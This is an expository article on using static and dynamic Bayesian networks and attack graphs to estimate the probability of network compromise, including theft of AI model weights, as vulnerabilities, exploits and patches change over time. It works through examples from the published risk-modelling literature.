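# Dynamic Bayesian networks for estimating compromise risk as vulnerabilities and patches change

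## Attack graphs, Bayesian networks and what a snapshot leaves out

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events joined by arrows, each with a table of probabilities. Security researchers use these networks to estimate how likely an intruder is to reach a valuable machine through flaws in the software around it. A dynamic Bayesian network repeats the diagram at successive points in time, so the estimate can change as vendors publish fixes, attackers write new tools and an intruder gains further access.

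These models estimate how likely it is that someone has taken a given asset by a given day. The asset might be a customer database or the weights of an AI model, which are the learned numbers a thief can copy to run the model without the developer. Rebuilding a hacked server does not get back files that were copied from it, so for weights the quantity to estimate is the probability that at least one theft has happened. The dynamic models grew out of a static method, which gives one probability for one state of a network.

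### Flaws, fixes and severity scores

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or configuration that an attacker can use to gain access or privileges. An exploit is the working code or procedure that uses the flaw. Vendors usually respond with a patch, an update that removes the flaw, but it protects a machine only after someone installs it there. Each publicly catalogued vulnerability has a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier. For example, CVE-2006-3747 is an error in the Apache web server that lets a remote attacker crash the server and possibly run code on it.

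The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of such flaws from 0 to 10. Its base score covers properties that stay constant: whether an attack can be made over a network, how complicated it is, whether it requires a login, and how much harm a successful attack does. In version 2 of the standard, which most of the early models use, the temporal score is the base score multiplied by factors for the state of exploit code, the state of the fix and the confidence in the report. In *Measuring Network Security Using Bayesian Network-Based Attack Graphs*, Frigault (2010) calculates a temporal score of 8.0 for a flaw with a base score of 9.4, proof-of-concept exploit code (a factor of 0.90) and a known workaround (0.95).

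Together, the factors can lower the base score by at most about a third. If the same 9.4 flaw had no proven exploit and an official fix, it would still score 7.0. A modeller who reads scores as probabilities would then give an attacker a 70% chance of success with an attack that nobody has yet shown to work.

The part of the score that varies with time is also hard to obtain. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, assesses only the base metrics, and it warns on the database's *Vulnerability Metrics* page that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". Version 4.0 of the standard renamed the temporal metrics "threat" metrics and removed the factors for available fixes and report confidence, according to *CVSS V4.0*, a guide from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. As a result, a vendor's release of a patch no longer lowers the score.

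Even base scores have become less uniform. NIST (2026) reported that CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has not routinely added its own severity score when the submitting organisation has supplied one, and it does not immediately analyse CVEs outside its priority criteria. A model that takes its inputs from the National Vulnerability Database now combines the judgements of many scorers.

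### From a graph of attacks to a probability

CVSS rates vulnerabilities individually, so its scores don't account for how intruders chain them. An attack graph is a directed graph of the attack steps available in a network and the conditions each step needs and creates.

Singhal and Ou (2011), in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, give an example in which one firewall lets internet traffic reach only a company's web server, and a second lets only the web server reach the database. The web server has the Apache flaw above, and the database software has a flaw of its own. The first attack step requires network access to the web server, a running Apache service and the flaw, and it lets the attacker run code on the server. From there the attacker can connect to the database, which was previously out of reach, and the second step uses that connection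 and the database flaw to take control of the data. Software such as MulVAL, which Singhal and Ou use, builds graphs of such steps automatically from descriptions of the network's configuration.

The graph shows what could happen as if every step were certain to work. Singhal and Ou therefore give each attack step a probability of success, assuming everything it needs is already in place. They base this probability on the attack complexity component of the CVSS score, using 0.2 for high complexity, 0.6 for medium and 0.9 for low. The Apache step gets 0.2 and the database step 0.6, so an attacker reaches the data with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

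They then add office workstations that can also reach the database. An attacker compromises one by luring a careless employee to a malicious web page (probability 0.8) and exploiting the browser (0.9), for a combined probability of 0.72. The attacker has a 0.2 probability of compromising the web server and reaching the database from there. In the other 0.8 of cases the attacker needs a workstation, which adds 0.8 × 0.72 = 0.576. The probability of reaching the database is therefore 0.776, and multiplying by 0.6 for the last step gives a 0.47 probability of compromising it.

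Singhal and Ou use such figures to compare repairs. Patching the web server lowers the database's risk only to 0.43, because attackers can still get in through the workstations. Patching the workstations brings it back to 0.12. Patching the database itself lowers it to 0, but only for the flaws in the graph. A zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers use before the vendor has released a patch, is by definition missing from the list, and Singhal and Ou name it as an open problem for the method.

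The choice of input probabilities matters more than any of these repairs except the last. *Measuring Network Security Using Dynamic Bayesian Network* (Frigault, Wang and colleagues, 2008) divides the whole CVSS score by ten to get a probability. The Apache flaw has a base score of 7.6 and the database flaw 8.5, so this rule would give the two-step attack a probability of 0.76 × 0.85, or about 0.65, where Singhal and Ou get 0.12. Neither rule is based on counts of how often attacks succeed. With a poorly chosen scale, the ranking of repairs may still be right, but the absolute probabilities will be wrong.

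### The static Bayesian network

Hand calculation becomes unwieldy once a graph has many overlapping routes, and this is where the Bayesian network comes in. Formally it is a directed graph without loops whose nodes are random variables. In an attack graph each variable is true if the attacker has achieved that step and false otherwise. Each node depends directly only on its parents, the nodes with arrows into it, and the probability of any complete combination of outcomes is a product with one factor for each node:

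P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The factors come from conditional probability tables. A node's table gives the probability that the node is true for each combination of its parents' states. If a step needs all of its preconditions, its table has a zero wherever any parent is false. If any one precondition is enough, the table has a zero only where every parent is false.

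The worked example of Frigault and colleagues has three exploits. An attacker can begin with A or with B, and each succeeds with probability 0.3. Either success opens the way to C, which works with probability 0.4 and reaches the goal. The network adds up four cases:

| A succeeds | B succeeds | Chance of this case | Chance that C then succeeds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
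| yes | no | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.4 | 0.084 |
| no | yes | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 | 0.4 | 0.084 |
| yes | yes | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 | 0.4 | 0.036 |

The products sum to 0.204, the probability that the attacker reaches the goal. Had C needed both A and B, only the last row would count and the answer would be 0.036. (The general rule in the same paper assigns the later exploit a probability of 1 as soon as any earlier one has succeeded, which would give 0.51. The paper's own table uses 0.4, and that is the sensible reading, since getting to a machine is a different thing from breaking into it.)

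Other modellers put the probabilities on the arrows. In *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs*, Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray give each arrow its own exploit. If a step needs all its preconditions, they multiply the exploits' probabilities. If any one precondition is enough, they take 1 minus the probability that every exploit fails. With a probability of 0.4 on both arrows into C, an attacker holding both A and B would succeed with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. The final answer would rise to about 0.226 because the attacker gets a second, separate try.

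This calculation also assumes that the attempts on A and B are independent. If A and B are the same flaw on two machines, and an attacker who can break one can always break the other, the chance of at least one success is 0.3 instead of 0.51, and the goal's probability drops from 0.204 to 0.12. Frigault and colleagues give this kind of dependence, where a flaw becomes easier to exploit on later attempts, as a main reason for using a Bayesian network, because a modeller can write it into the probability tables. The network can also be used to reason backwards from evidence. In the independent case, if an investigator finds that C has succeeded, the probability that the attacker had used A rises from 0.3 to 0.12 / 0.204, or 0.59.

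The ban on loops causes some trouble because real networks contain many of them. For example, two servers may each be able to attack the other. Wang, Islam and colleagues handle loops in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric* by counting only an attacker's first arrival at each point in the graph.

### What 0.204 does not contain

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues interpret such a number as the share of attackers who compromise the resource, among all who attack the network "over a given time period". But they never specify the period, and the calculation does not depend on its length. They also state that they use one fixed probability for each flaw and leave aside values that vary over time.

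The graph and its tables therefore don't specify what period 0.204 covers. Over three months of exposure, the risk is 20% if the figure describes one attacker's whole campaign over that time. If it describes each month's attacks, and the months are independent, the risk is 1 − 0.796³, or 50%. If it describes each week's attacks, and the weeks are independent, the risk over thirteen weeks is 95%.

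A flaw may become public on a Monday, a working exploit may appear that Friday, and an administrator may install the patch ten days later, but the base score stays the same throughout. One can delete the flaw from the graph on the day of the patch and recompute, as Singhal and Ou do to compare repairs, but this produces a second snapshot that doesn't account for what an attacker may have done between the two.

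That last gap is the serious one, because a snapshot doesn't record what an intruder has already done. Suppose an intruder gets through step A in the first week and fails at C. In the second week the intruder's chance of reaching the goal is 0.4, since A is already done, but the static network, run again, still gives 0.204. If the administrator then patches the flaw behind A, a new snapshot treats that route as closed although the intruder is already past it. Poolsappasit and colleagues make a related criticism of an earlier attack-tree model, that the probability of an attack can change during a system's lifetime and a static model cannot reflect the change. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) surveys more than 30 graphical methods and divides them along two main lines, one of which separates static methods from "sequential" ones that can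 represent time and order. A dynamic Bayesian network is sequential because it links each copy of the network to the one before.

### Hazard rate and survival probability

The missing ingredient is a rate. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Think of a bicycle locked outside a railway station, where thieves take bicycles at a steady rate of 0.02 a month. The condition "not yet" matters, because a bicycle stolen in March cannot be stolen again in April. The survival probability is the chance that the bicycle is still there after a given time. At a constant rate,

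survival probability = exp(−rate × time)

chance that the event has happened = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

After twelve months the exponent is 0.02 × 12 = 0.24, so the probability that the bicycle is still there is 0.79 and the probability that it has been stolen is 0.21. Adding up twelve monthly chances of 2% would give 24%, which is too high because it counts thefts of a bicycle that has already been stolen. The error is small at first but grows with time, and the sum eventually exceeds 100%.

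Rates seldom stay constant. If the owner moves the bicycle after six months to a station where thieves are three times as active, the exponent becomes 0.02 × 6 + 0.06 × 6 = 0.48, and the chance of theft within the year rises to 38%. In general, we add up rate × time over each stretch and put the total into the same formula. In a computer network, a stretch might begin when an exploit appears or end when a patch is installed.

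The idea predates CVSS-based graphs in security. Frigault's literature review describes work by Dacier and colleagues, who assumed that an attacker's success over time follows the exponential distribution in the formula above and measured security as a mean time to failure. At a constant rate, that mean is 1 divided by the rate, or 50 months for the bicycle at the first station. The example from Frigault and colleagues gives no time period for its probability of 0.204, so we have to assume one to calculate a rate. If the rate is constant, a period of one quarter gives 0.076 a month, and a period of one week gives a rate thirteen times as high.

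For model weights, we want to estimate the probability that the first theft has happened by a given date, when the hazard rate changes with every disclosure, exploit, patch and foothold.

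## How a dynamic Bayesian network carries an attack graph through time

A dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) divides time into slices, such as weeks, and places a copy of the attack graph in each one. Arrows within a slice work as they do in a static network. Arrows between slices carry forward what the attacker has already achieved, which a series of snapshots loses. "Dynamic" refers to a system that changes, as Murphy (2002) explains in *Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, but the structure of the graph stays the same throughout.

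### A prior network and a two-slice network

A DBN has two parts. The prior network is an ordinary Bayesian network that gives P(X₁), the probabilities for the first slice. The two-slice network gives P(Xₜ | Xₜ₋₁), the probabilities for any later slice given the state of the slice before it. Xₜ stands for all the variables in slice t, including each attack step and anything else the modeller includes, such as whether a patch is in place.

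As in the static case, P(Xₜ | Xₜ₋₁) is a product with one factor for each node, namely the node's probability given its parents. The difference is that a node's parents can now be in its own slice or in the previous one. The probability of a whole history over n slices is then

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁) × P(X₂ | X₁) × P(X₃ | X₂) × … × P(Xₙ | Xₙ₋₁)

This compact form depends on two assumptions. The first, the Markov assumption, is that each slice depends on the past only through the slice immediately before it. A modeller can still account for earlier events by adding variables that record them. If an intruder stole a password in March and could use it in June, a variable for "attacker has the password" can carry that fact through April and May. The assumption does rule out effects of any history that no variable records, such as how long the intruder has been inside.

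Under the stationary assumption, every step from one weekly slice to the next uses the same probability tables, so one set of tables can describe any number of weeks. The danger of a software flaw changes as exploits and patches appear, but a modeller can often represent that change with another variable. For example, a variable for "exploit code is public" can switch from false to true, and the attack step's table can give a low chance of success when it is false and a high chance when it is true. The chance of success then jumps when the code appears, even though the tables stay the same. A modeller who knows the date of an event, such as the installation of a patch, can enter it as an input. The assumption fails when the tables themselves drift, for instance if attackers become more skilled each month and no variable represents their skill.

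### Moving forward, and revising the past

In an illustrative network with one server and weekly time slices, an attacker who does not control the server has a 10% chance of taking it in any given week, and an attacker who controls it keeps it. To find the probability of a state this week, we multiply the probability of each state last week by the chance of moving from it to this week's state, then add the results. If the attacker starts without control, the probability that they control the server is 0.1 after one week, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 after two, and 0.19 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.1 = 0.271 after three.

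Suppose a monitoring tool raises an alert in 50% of the weeks when the attacker controls the server, and a false alert in 5% of the weeks when the server is clean. It raises no alert in weeks 1 and 2, then raises one in week 3. Each week we move the probabilities forward and then apply Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to the states that make the observation more likely. After the first week the probability of control is 0.055 instead of 0.1, and after the second it is 0.085 instead of 0.19. Moving forward to week 3 gives 0.18, and the alert raises it to 0.68.

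The alert also changes the estimate for week 2. If the attacker already controlled the server in week 2, the chance of an alert in week 3 was 0.5. If the server was still clean in week 2, the chance was only 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095. Given these chances, the alert raises the probability that the attacker had control in week 2 from 0.085 to 0.33. If the developer had moved a set of model weights off the server at the end of week 2, the revised probability would be the one to use in judging whether the attacker could have copied them. The forward calculation is called filtering, and the backward revision is called smoothing.

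### The 2008 model

Frigault and colleagues turned their static attack-graph network into a DBN by adding two nodes for every attack step. One holds the flaw's CVSS base score, and the other holds the product of its temporal factors. If the attacker has met a step's preconditions, the step succeeds with probability

base score × temporal product ÷ 10

An attack step depends on its base score, its temporal product, the earlier steps in the same time slice, and its own state in the previous slice.

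The arrows between slices depend on what the user can observe. A network administrator can look up the scores but usually cannot see whether an attacker has succeeded, so the arrows join each attack step to its own copy in the next slice. If the attacker has carried out the step in one slice, its probability in the next is 1; otherwise, its probability is the same as in the first slice. Frigault and colleagues defend this rule because one successful exploit leads to more exploits of the same flaw, but they say that more realistic rules certainly exist.

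The rule also fits a common assumption in attack-graph research, that attackers never give up access once they have it. Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues (2015), in *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs*, call that assumption reasonable in most cases. It holds for theft, because no defender can take back a copied file, but not for control of a server that administrators have since rebuilt. The 2008 model can't represent that loss of control, because a completed step can never become false again.

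Organisations that maintain the scores have the opposite problem. They know the base score and receive incident reports, but they need to estimate how mature the exploit code is. For them, Frigault and colleagues make the exploit-maturity score the hidden variable and draw the arrows between slices from one maturity node to the next. In their example, incident reports put the chance of exploiting a flaw called addusrphp at 0.66. Its base score is 7.5, so the implied maturity factor is 0.66 / 0.75 = 0.88. A flaw called sunvect has a base score of 10 and a reported chance of 0.94, which gives a factor of 0.94. (The attacker needs addusrphp to get to sunvect, so the 0.94 has to be the chance for an attacker who has already got past addusrphp. Otherwise more attackers would finish the route than start it.)

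CVSS allows only four values for this factor: 0.85 for unproven exploit code, 0.90 for a proof of concept, 0.95 for functional code and 1.00 for code in wide use. Because these levels are so close together, a small error in the incident counts can move a flaw from one to the next, so the model also considers the level in the previous slice. The paper is inconsistent about how. In its text, a calculated value of 0.94 stays at "proof of concept" with certainty if that was the previous level. In its printed table, the same case has a 30% chance of staying there and a 70% chance of rising to "functional". The table also lets an estimate fall to a lower level at once, which seems backwards because exploit code rarely becomes less available once published. Frigault and colleagues offer these numbers only as an illustration.

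### Three slices of the same network

The administrator's case uses the same two flaws. The attacker has to exploit addusrphp before reaching the goal, which is to exploit sunvect. Neither flaw has proven exploit code, so both get a temporal product of 0.85. This gives addusrphp a probability of 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 and sunvect, once the attacker is past addusrphp, a probability of 0.85. The goal's probability in the first time slice is 0.6375 × 0.85 = 0.54.

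The paper gives no goal probability for later slices, but we can continue the calculation with the rule it states. In each slice, an attacker who has completed neither step gets a try at both, and an attacker who has completed only addusrphp gets another try at sunvect. For the second slice this gives

0.542 + 0.096 × 0.85 + 0.3625 × 0.542 = 0.82

where 0.096 is the chance that the attacker got past addusrphp in the opening slice and failed at sunvect, and 0.3625 is the chance that the attacker failed at addusrphp.

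| Slice | Neither step done | Only addusrphp done | Goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

The goal's probability passes 0.99 in the fifth slice only because more slices have passed. Nobody has published exploit code or installed a patch, and the attacker is no more skilled than before. If exploit code for both flaws came into wide use at the start of the third slice, the temporal product would rise from 0.85 to 1, and the goal's probability in that slice would be 0.97 instead of 0.93. Letting one more slice pass raises the probability by more than that, even though the model is meant to represent events like the spread of exploit code.

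These figures depend on correcting an omission in the paper. Its between-slice table for sunvect has only one parent, sunvect's own state in the previous slice, and leaves out addusrphp. If we follow the table literally, an attacker who has not yet reached the goal has a 0.85 chance of doing so in the next slice, whether or not addusrphp has worked. The goal's probability in the second slice would then be 0.93, while the probability of having got past addusrphp would be only 0.87, which is impossible because the only route to sunvect goes through addusrphp. The paper's within-slice table includes the dependence, so the calculation above keeps it.

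The probability that the attacker reaches the goal rises from 0.54 to 0.93 because the DBN applies the severity score once per slice, although the score has no unit of time. A static network can leave the period unspecified, but in a DBN the slice length determines how fast the modelled attacker works. The probability reaches 0.93 after three days with daily slices and after three months with monthly slices.

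In *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation*, Neagu, Sterian and Irofti (2026) simulate how networks of hijacked machines spread. They still divide CVSS scores by 10 to get exploit probabilities, combine these into one probability of full compromise for each machine, and let the attacker try each targeted machine once per time interval. They call the conversion "not ideal" and leave a better one outside the scope of the paper. The conversion is defensible for their purpose because they compare ways of choosing targets, and every strategy faces the same probabilities. But their intervals have no length in days, so the simulated speed of spread can't be used to estimate how long a real infection would take.

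### Giving each probability a period

The repair is to state what period each probability covers. Suppose an attacker has probability p of completing a step within a period T. If the model uses slices of length d, the probability for one slice should be

p for one slice = 1 − (1 − p)^(d/T)

This is because 1 − p is the chance that the step has not happened by the end of T, and at a constant hazard rate, the chance that it has not happened by the end of a shorter period d is (1 − p)^(d/T). This is the survival formula from the bicycle example, with a rate of −ln(1 − p) / T.

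If, for illustration, both probabilities in the 2008 example cover one quarter, then for monthly slices 0.6375 becomes 1 − 0.3625^(1/3) = 0.287, and 0.85 becomes 1 − 0.15^(1/3) = 0.469. The goal's probability over three monthly slices is then 0.13, 0.30 and 0.46. Using the quarterly probabilities unconverted in each monthly slice would give 0.54, 0.82 and 0.93.

This repair is exact for a single step but only approximate for a chain. For the same quarter, one quarterly slice gives 0.54, three monthly slices give 0.46, thirteen weekly slices give 0.41 and daily slices give 0.40. The estimates differ because the model lets an attacker complete both steps within one slice. With a quarterly slice, an attacker who gets past addusrphp in the last week of the quarter still gets a whole quarter's chance at sunvect. A modeller can instead require the attacker to complete addusrphp in an earlier slice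 than sunvect. The estimates are then too low, at 0.30 for monthly slices, 0.37 for weekly and 0.39 for daily. Both versions approach 0.39 as the slices get shorter.

Slices should therefore be short compared with the time the attack steps take, and running the model both ways shows whether they are short enough. Continuous-time Bayesian networks avoid slices by working with rates directly. Ng's *Survey of Bayesian Models for Modelling of Stochastic Temporal Processes* covers them alongside DBNs.

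The formula assumes that the hazard rate stays constant within T. As Murphy explains, a state that repeats with a fixed probability has a geometric waiting time, so the chance of the wait ending in the next slice is always the same. An attacker who has worked on a flaw for ten weeks is then no closer to success than one who started this morning. This may be reasonable for a crowd of unrelated attackers who scan the internet, but it is less so for one team that studies its target. Murphy also describes extended networks that track how long a state has lasted. The formula also needs a value for T, which a modeller has to get from data on how long attackers take, because no CVSS score contains it.

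### Two things that researchers call "dynamic"

Many papers on "dynamic" attack graphs don't contain a DBN. Poolsappasit and colleagues use "dynamic risk assessment" to mean updating a fixed network when evidence of an attack comes in. In their small example, a remote attacker can gain full control of a file server through a flaw in either its file-transfer software or its remote-login software. Before any attack, the probability that the attacker has exploited the remote-login flaw is 0.49. When the administrator discovers that someone has taken over the server, that probability rises to 0.81. The calculation doesn't include time, so the result is the same whether the discovery comes on the first day or the three-hundredth.

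In the 2008 model, by contrast, the danger from the flaws can change as exploits and fixes appear. The two ideas are easy to confuse because both produce a probability that changes while the system is running. *Dynamic Causal Attack Graph based Cyber-security Risk Assessment Framework for CTCS System* (2025) describes the assumptions of an earlier method that used a "dynamic Bayesian attack graph" as "restrictive and static".

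An estimate of cumulative risk needs both kinds of updating, and it must track the state of the flaws separately from the state of the attacker. The graph in *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) works this way. At each time step, it sets the chance of exploiting any patched flaw to zero. A separate marker records which machines the attacker has already compromised, and the attacker can use these to move further through the network. A patch therefore prevents further exploitation of a flaw but doesn't remove an attacker who has already used it.

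### The case for recomputing instead

Muñoz-González and colleagues accept that the 2008 model is correct in theory, but they think a DBN is too complex for real networks. They argue that exploit probabilities change over days or weeks, which is slow enough to treat them as constant. When a probability does change, they would update the table and run the static network again. They repeat this advice in a later paper, *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016), and say to handle a patch by setting the probability of exploiting the patched flaw to zero.

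A table of every combination of states for a 40-node attack graph would take up 8,192 gigabytes. A static network can avoid this through the junction tree algorithm, which groups nodes into small clusters and passes results between them. On random graphs of 130 nodes, with at most two parents per node, it took less than a second, while an older method took almost 1,000 seconds. A DBN can lose most of that saving. Murphy shows that the exact forward calculation may need a joint table over every node that has an arrow into the next time slice, which in the 2008 model means every attack step. With 40 steps, the table could have 2⁴⁰ entries and again take up 8,192 gigabytes.

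Keeping one probability per node and treating the nodes as independent at the start of each slice is a shortcut that introduces error. In the two-flaw example, with the original probabilities, it gives 0.54, 0.88 and 0.98 instead of 0.54, 0.82 and 0.93. Most attackers who have completed addusrphp have also completed sunvect, so assuming independence counts too many of them as still halfway. Murphy warns that such errors accumulate when states change by fixed rules and observations are scarce. Both conditions are common in attack graphs, where completed steps stay completed and intruders go unseen.

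Murphy adds that random sampling methods work best under those conditions. A computer can simulate many attack histories slice by slice and count how many reach the goal. Each history needs only one true-or-false value per step, and 100,000 histories are enough to estimate a probability near 0.5 to within about 0.3 percentage points. The amount of computation is therefore an objection to exact calculation on large graphs, but not to DBNs themselves.

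Changes over days or weeks are slow for an administrator handling an alert this afternoon, but not for someone estimating the chance of a theft over six months, when dozens of flaws may come and go. Changes may also be getting faster. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, 2026) models flaws as a queue waiting for patches while attackers gather around each one, and measures risk by the total number of exploits of a flaw before it is patched. In this model, AI that speeds up attackers and defenders by the same proportion can still leave defenders worse off, because patching capacity becomes the bottleneck and the expected number of exploits can grow without limit. This theoretical result doesn't measure how fast real networks change, but it shows that we can't assume the two accelerations cancel out.

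A more basic problem with recomputing is that it ignores the progress an attacker has already made. Consider the two-flaw example with monthly slices and the illustrative period of one quarter, and suppose the administrator patches addusrphp at the end of the second month. If we follow the 2016 advice, set the probability of exploiting addusrphp to zero and run the static network again, the goal's probability drops to zero. In the DBN, there is already a 0.30 chance that the attacker has reached the goal and a 0.19 chance that the attacker is past addusrphp and still working on sunvect. By the end of the third month the goal's probability is 0.30 + 0.19 × 0.469 = 0.39. If the administrator had found the intruder, the static network could use that as evidence, as Muñoz-González and colleagues propose. It has no such evidence for undetected intruders, and they assume in their model that intrusion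 detection misses some events.

Recomputing doesn't give a cumulative figure either. Each run gives the probability for one moment, and it isn't obvious how to combine them. If one treats the runs as independent, the chance that at least one attack reaches the goal over the quarter in the example is 0.35 with monthly runs, 0.12 with weekly runs and 0.02 with daily runs, while the DBN gives 0.46, 0.41 and 0.40. The combined figure falls further below the DBN's as the runs become more frequent, because every run puts the attacker back at the beginning and few attackers complete both steps in a single day. One could fix this by starting each run from the results of the last one, but that means carrying forward the joint probabilities of where the attacker might be, which is what a DBN does.

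The advice to recompute still holds for several common tasks. For deciding which flaw to fix today, a static network is simpler and usually sufficient. In the 2016 paper, Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that administrators use these probabilities to set priorities, so exact values matter less than large differences between them. The advice also holds during a known intrusion, when investigators want new estimates within seconds of each finding and conditions barely change between findings. It holds, too, when the period covered by the exploit probabilities is unknown, because a cumulative figure from a DBN would then depend mostly on an arbitrary slice length.

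## When a working exploit becomes available

An attacker can't complete a step in an attack graph without a working exploit for the flaw behind it. The 2008 model of Frigault and colleagues represents exploit availability with a score between 0.85 and 1, so an attacker with no exploit has almost the same estimated chance of success as one with publicly available code. A DBN can instead give each flaw its own node, which records the flaw's current stage in its life cycle.

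### A vulnerability's life as a node

A flaw starts out unknown, until someone finds it and keeps it private, perhaps while the vendor prepares a fix. Disclosure makes the flaw public. Someone may then write a working exploit, which may spread until any attacker can use it. If a flaw had to pass through these five states in order, no exploit could exist before disclosure, and the model would rule out many zero-days. The table below therefore adds a sixth state, in which a few attackers have a working exploit for a flaw that is still secret. Each row gives the chances for next week, and all the numbers are illustrative.

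| State this week | Unknown | Known privately | Private exploit | Disclosed, no exploit | Disclosed, exploit exists | Exploit widely shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 0.985 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Known privately | 0 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Private exploit | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Disclosed, no exploit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Disclosed, exploit exists | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
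| Exploit widely shared | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If someone finds the flaw today, moving the table forward four weeks gives a 15% chance that attackers have a working exploit by then. In about three-fifths of those cases the flaw is still undisclosed, so a model that starts at disclosure would miss them.

The attack step then gets an arrow from the flaw's node. The step's probability of success is zero in the three states without an exploit. In the "private exploit" state, it is the chance that this attacker has the exploit multiplied by the chance that the exploit works. Once everyone has the code, it is just the chance that the exploit works. All machines that run the software share the flaw's node, so the model also captures the dependence between machines with the same flaw. Each machine has a separate variable for whether it is patched.

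The private states are the hardest to quantify because people who know about a secret flaw rarely publish dates. Ablon (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied 207 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016 to estimate how long such flaws stay undiscovered and how often someone else finds the same one. Those two quantities determine the probabilities of leaving the private state in the "private exploit" row. Counts of zero-days that defenders have caught are less useful here. Google Threat Intelligence Group notes that every zero-day in its 2025 dataset has a patch, so the data can't include exploits that nobody has noticed yet.

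A fixed weekly chance of leaving a state also fits the period just after disclosure poorly. CPO Magazine (2024) reports figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, for flaws that attackers first exploited in 2023 after a patch was out. Attackers exploited 12% of them within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month. A constant daily chance that reaches 56% after thirty days would give only 3% after one day and 17% after a week. To reproduce the higher early rate, a modeller can split "disclosed, no exploit" into several states by age, such as first day, rest of the first week, rest of the first month and older, each with its own row in the transition table. The table stays stationary because the state now includes the flaw's age.

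### CVSS weights and Frei's curve

Early modellers had no such data and used the CVSS temporal factors, whose product lies between 0.67 and 1. These factors adjust a severity score and were not designed to measure the chance that an exploit exists.

Another early source is Stefan Frei's 2009 doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich, which fitted curves to the time between a flaw's disclosure and the appearance of an exploit or a patch. Abraham and Nair (2015), in *Predictive Cyber Security Analytics Framework*, use his curve for exploits:

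F(t) = 1 − (k/t)^a, with a = 0.26 and k = 0.00161

Here t is the flaw's age in days, and F(t) is the probability that an exploit is available by then.

| Age of the flaw | F(t) |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.81 |
| 10 days | 0.90 |
| 150 days | 0.95 |
| 300 days | 0.96 |

Frei's curve passes one half 33 minutes after disclosure. It covers only the time after disclosure, so any exploit that existed earlier can appear only as part of this initial jump. The weight then rises by only 0.14 between day 1 and day 150. The lowest CVSS exploit weight, 0.85, matches the curve's value for a flaw between two and three days old. For older flaws, replacing the CVSS weight with the curve changes the result very little.

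### Abraham and Nair's daily matrices

Abraham and Nair wanted to show how a network's security changes as its flaws age. Their example has four machines behind a firewall, and the attacker wants full control of the fourth. Each of the six known flaws has a CVSS exploitability score out of 10, which is the part of the base score that measures how easy an attack is. The flaws in the web server and in two services on the fourth machine score 10. The others are in an office program (8.6), a database (7.9) and Linux (3.4).

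They model the attack as a Markov chain, in which the attacker moves from flaw to flaw with probabilities that depend only on the current position. The probability of moving from state i to flaw j is that flaw's share of the total weight:

p(i, j) = F(tⱼ) × eⱼ ÷ (sum of F(t) × e over all flaws reachable from i)

where e is the exploitability score. They recalculate the whole matrix every day as the flaws get older.

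Because the formula divides by the total, ageing has even less effect than it does on the curve alone. Suppose an attacker in this network has to choose between the database flaw and the Linux flaw. On 18 March 2014, when the newest of the six flaws became public, the database flaw is 29 days old and gets a share of 0.698. After another 150 days, its share is 0.699.

Abraham and Nair track three quantities over 150 days. The expected number of steps to the goal rises, and they interpret this as less effort for the attacker, although more steps should mean more effort. They suggest that a security team might set a threshold of 4.86 steps and conclude that its systems are "safe" for the next 50 days while the expected number of steps stays above it. The likelihood of reaching the goal dips in the first few days, then rises, and tapers off after day 50. The expected impact of an attack falls,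 which they attribute to attackers switching to paths with less damaging flaws as exploits for those flaws appear.

They also simulate 2,000 attacks. The most common attack takes three steps with the flaws at their current ages and four steps once they have aged 300 days. The simulated attacker visits a flaw in the fourth machine's management controller most often and the Linux flaw least often, so they advise patching in that order. This is a reasonable use of the model, because the ranking follows mostly from the exploitability scores and the network's layout and would probably stay the same with a better curve.

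The model can't estimate whether a breach will happen, because every simulated attack succeeds. In an absorbing Markov chain, where the attacker can always reach the goal and never leaves it, the probability of getting there eventually is 1. The web server shows why. It is the only machine the attacker can reach from outside, so its flaw is the only option in the first step, and dividing its weight by the total gives a probability of 1. If the chance that an exploit existed were 1% instead of 81%, the result would still be 1. (This also makes their "likelihood of reaching the goal" hard to interpret. Their simulation has a single absorbing state, for which the likelihood would have to be 1 on every day.)

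A longer version of the paper, *A Predictive Framework for Cyber Security Analytics Using Attack Graphs* (2015), describes the attacker as remaining at the goal until the security team removes them, but the matrix has no transition for this removal. The model also doesn't represent days passing during an attack. Each day's matrix describes a complete attack from start to finish, so the result is a series of snapshots. To get a breach probability, one would drop the division by the total, give each step a daily probability, and treat the remainder as the chance that the attacker makes no progress that day.

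### What recent figures measure

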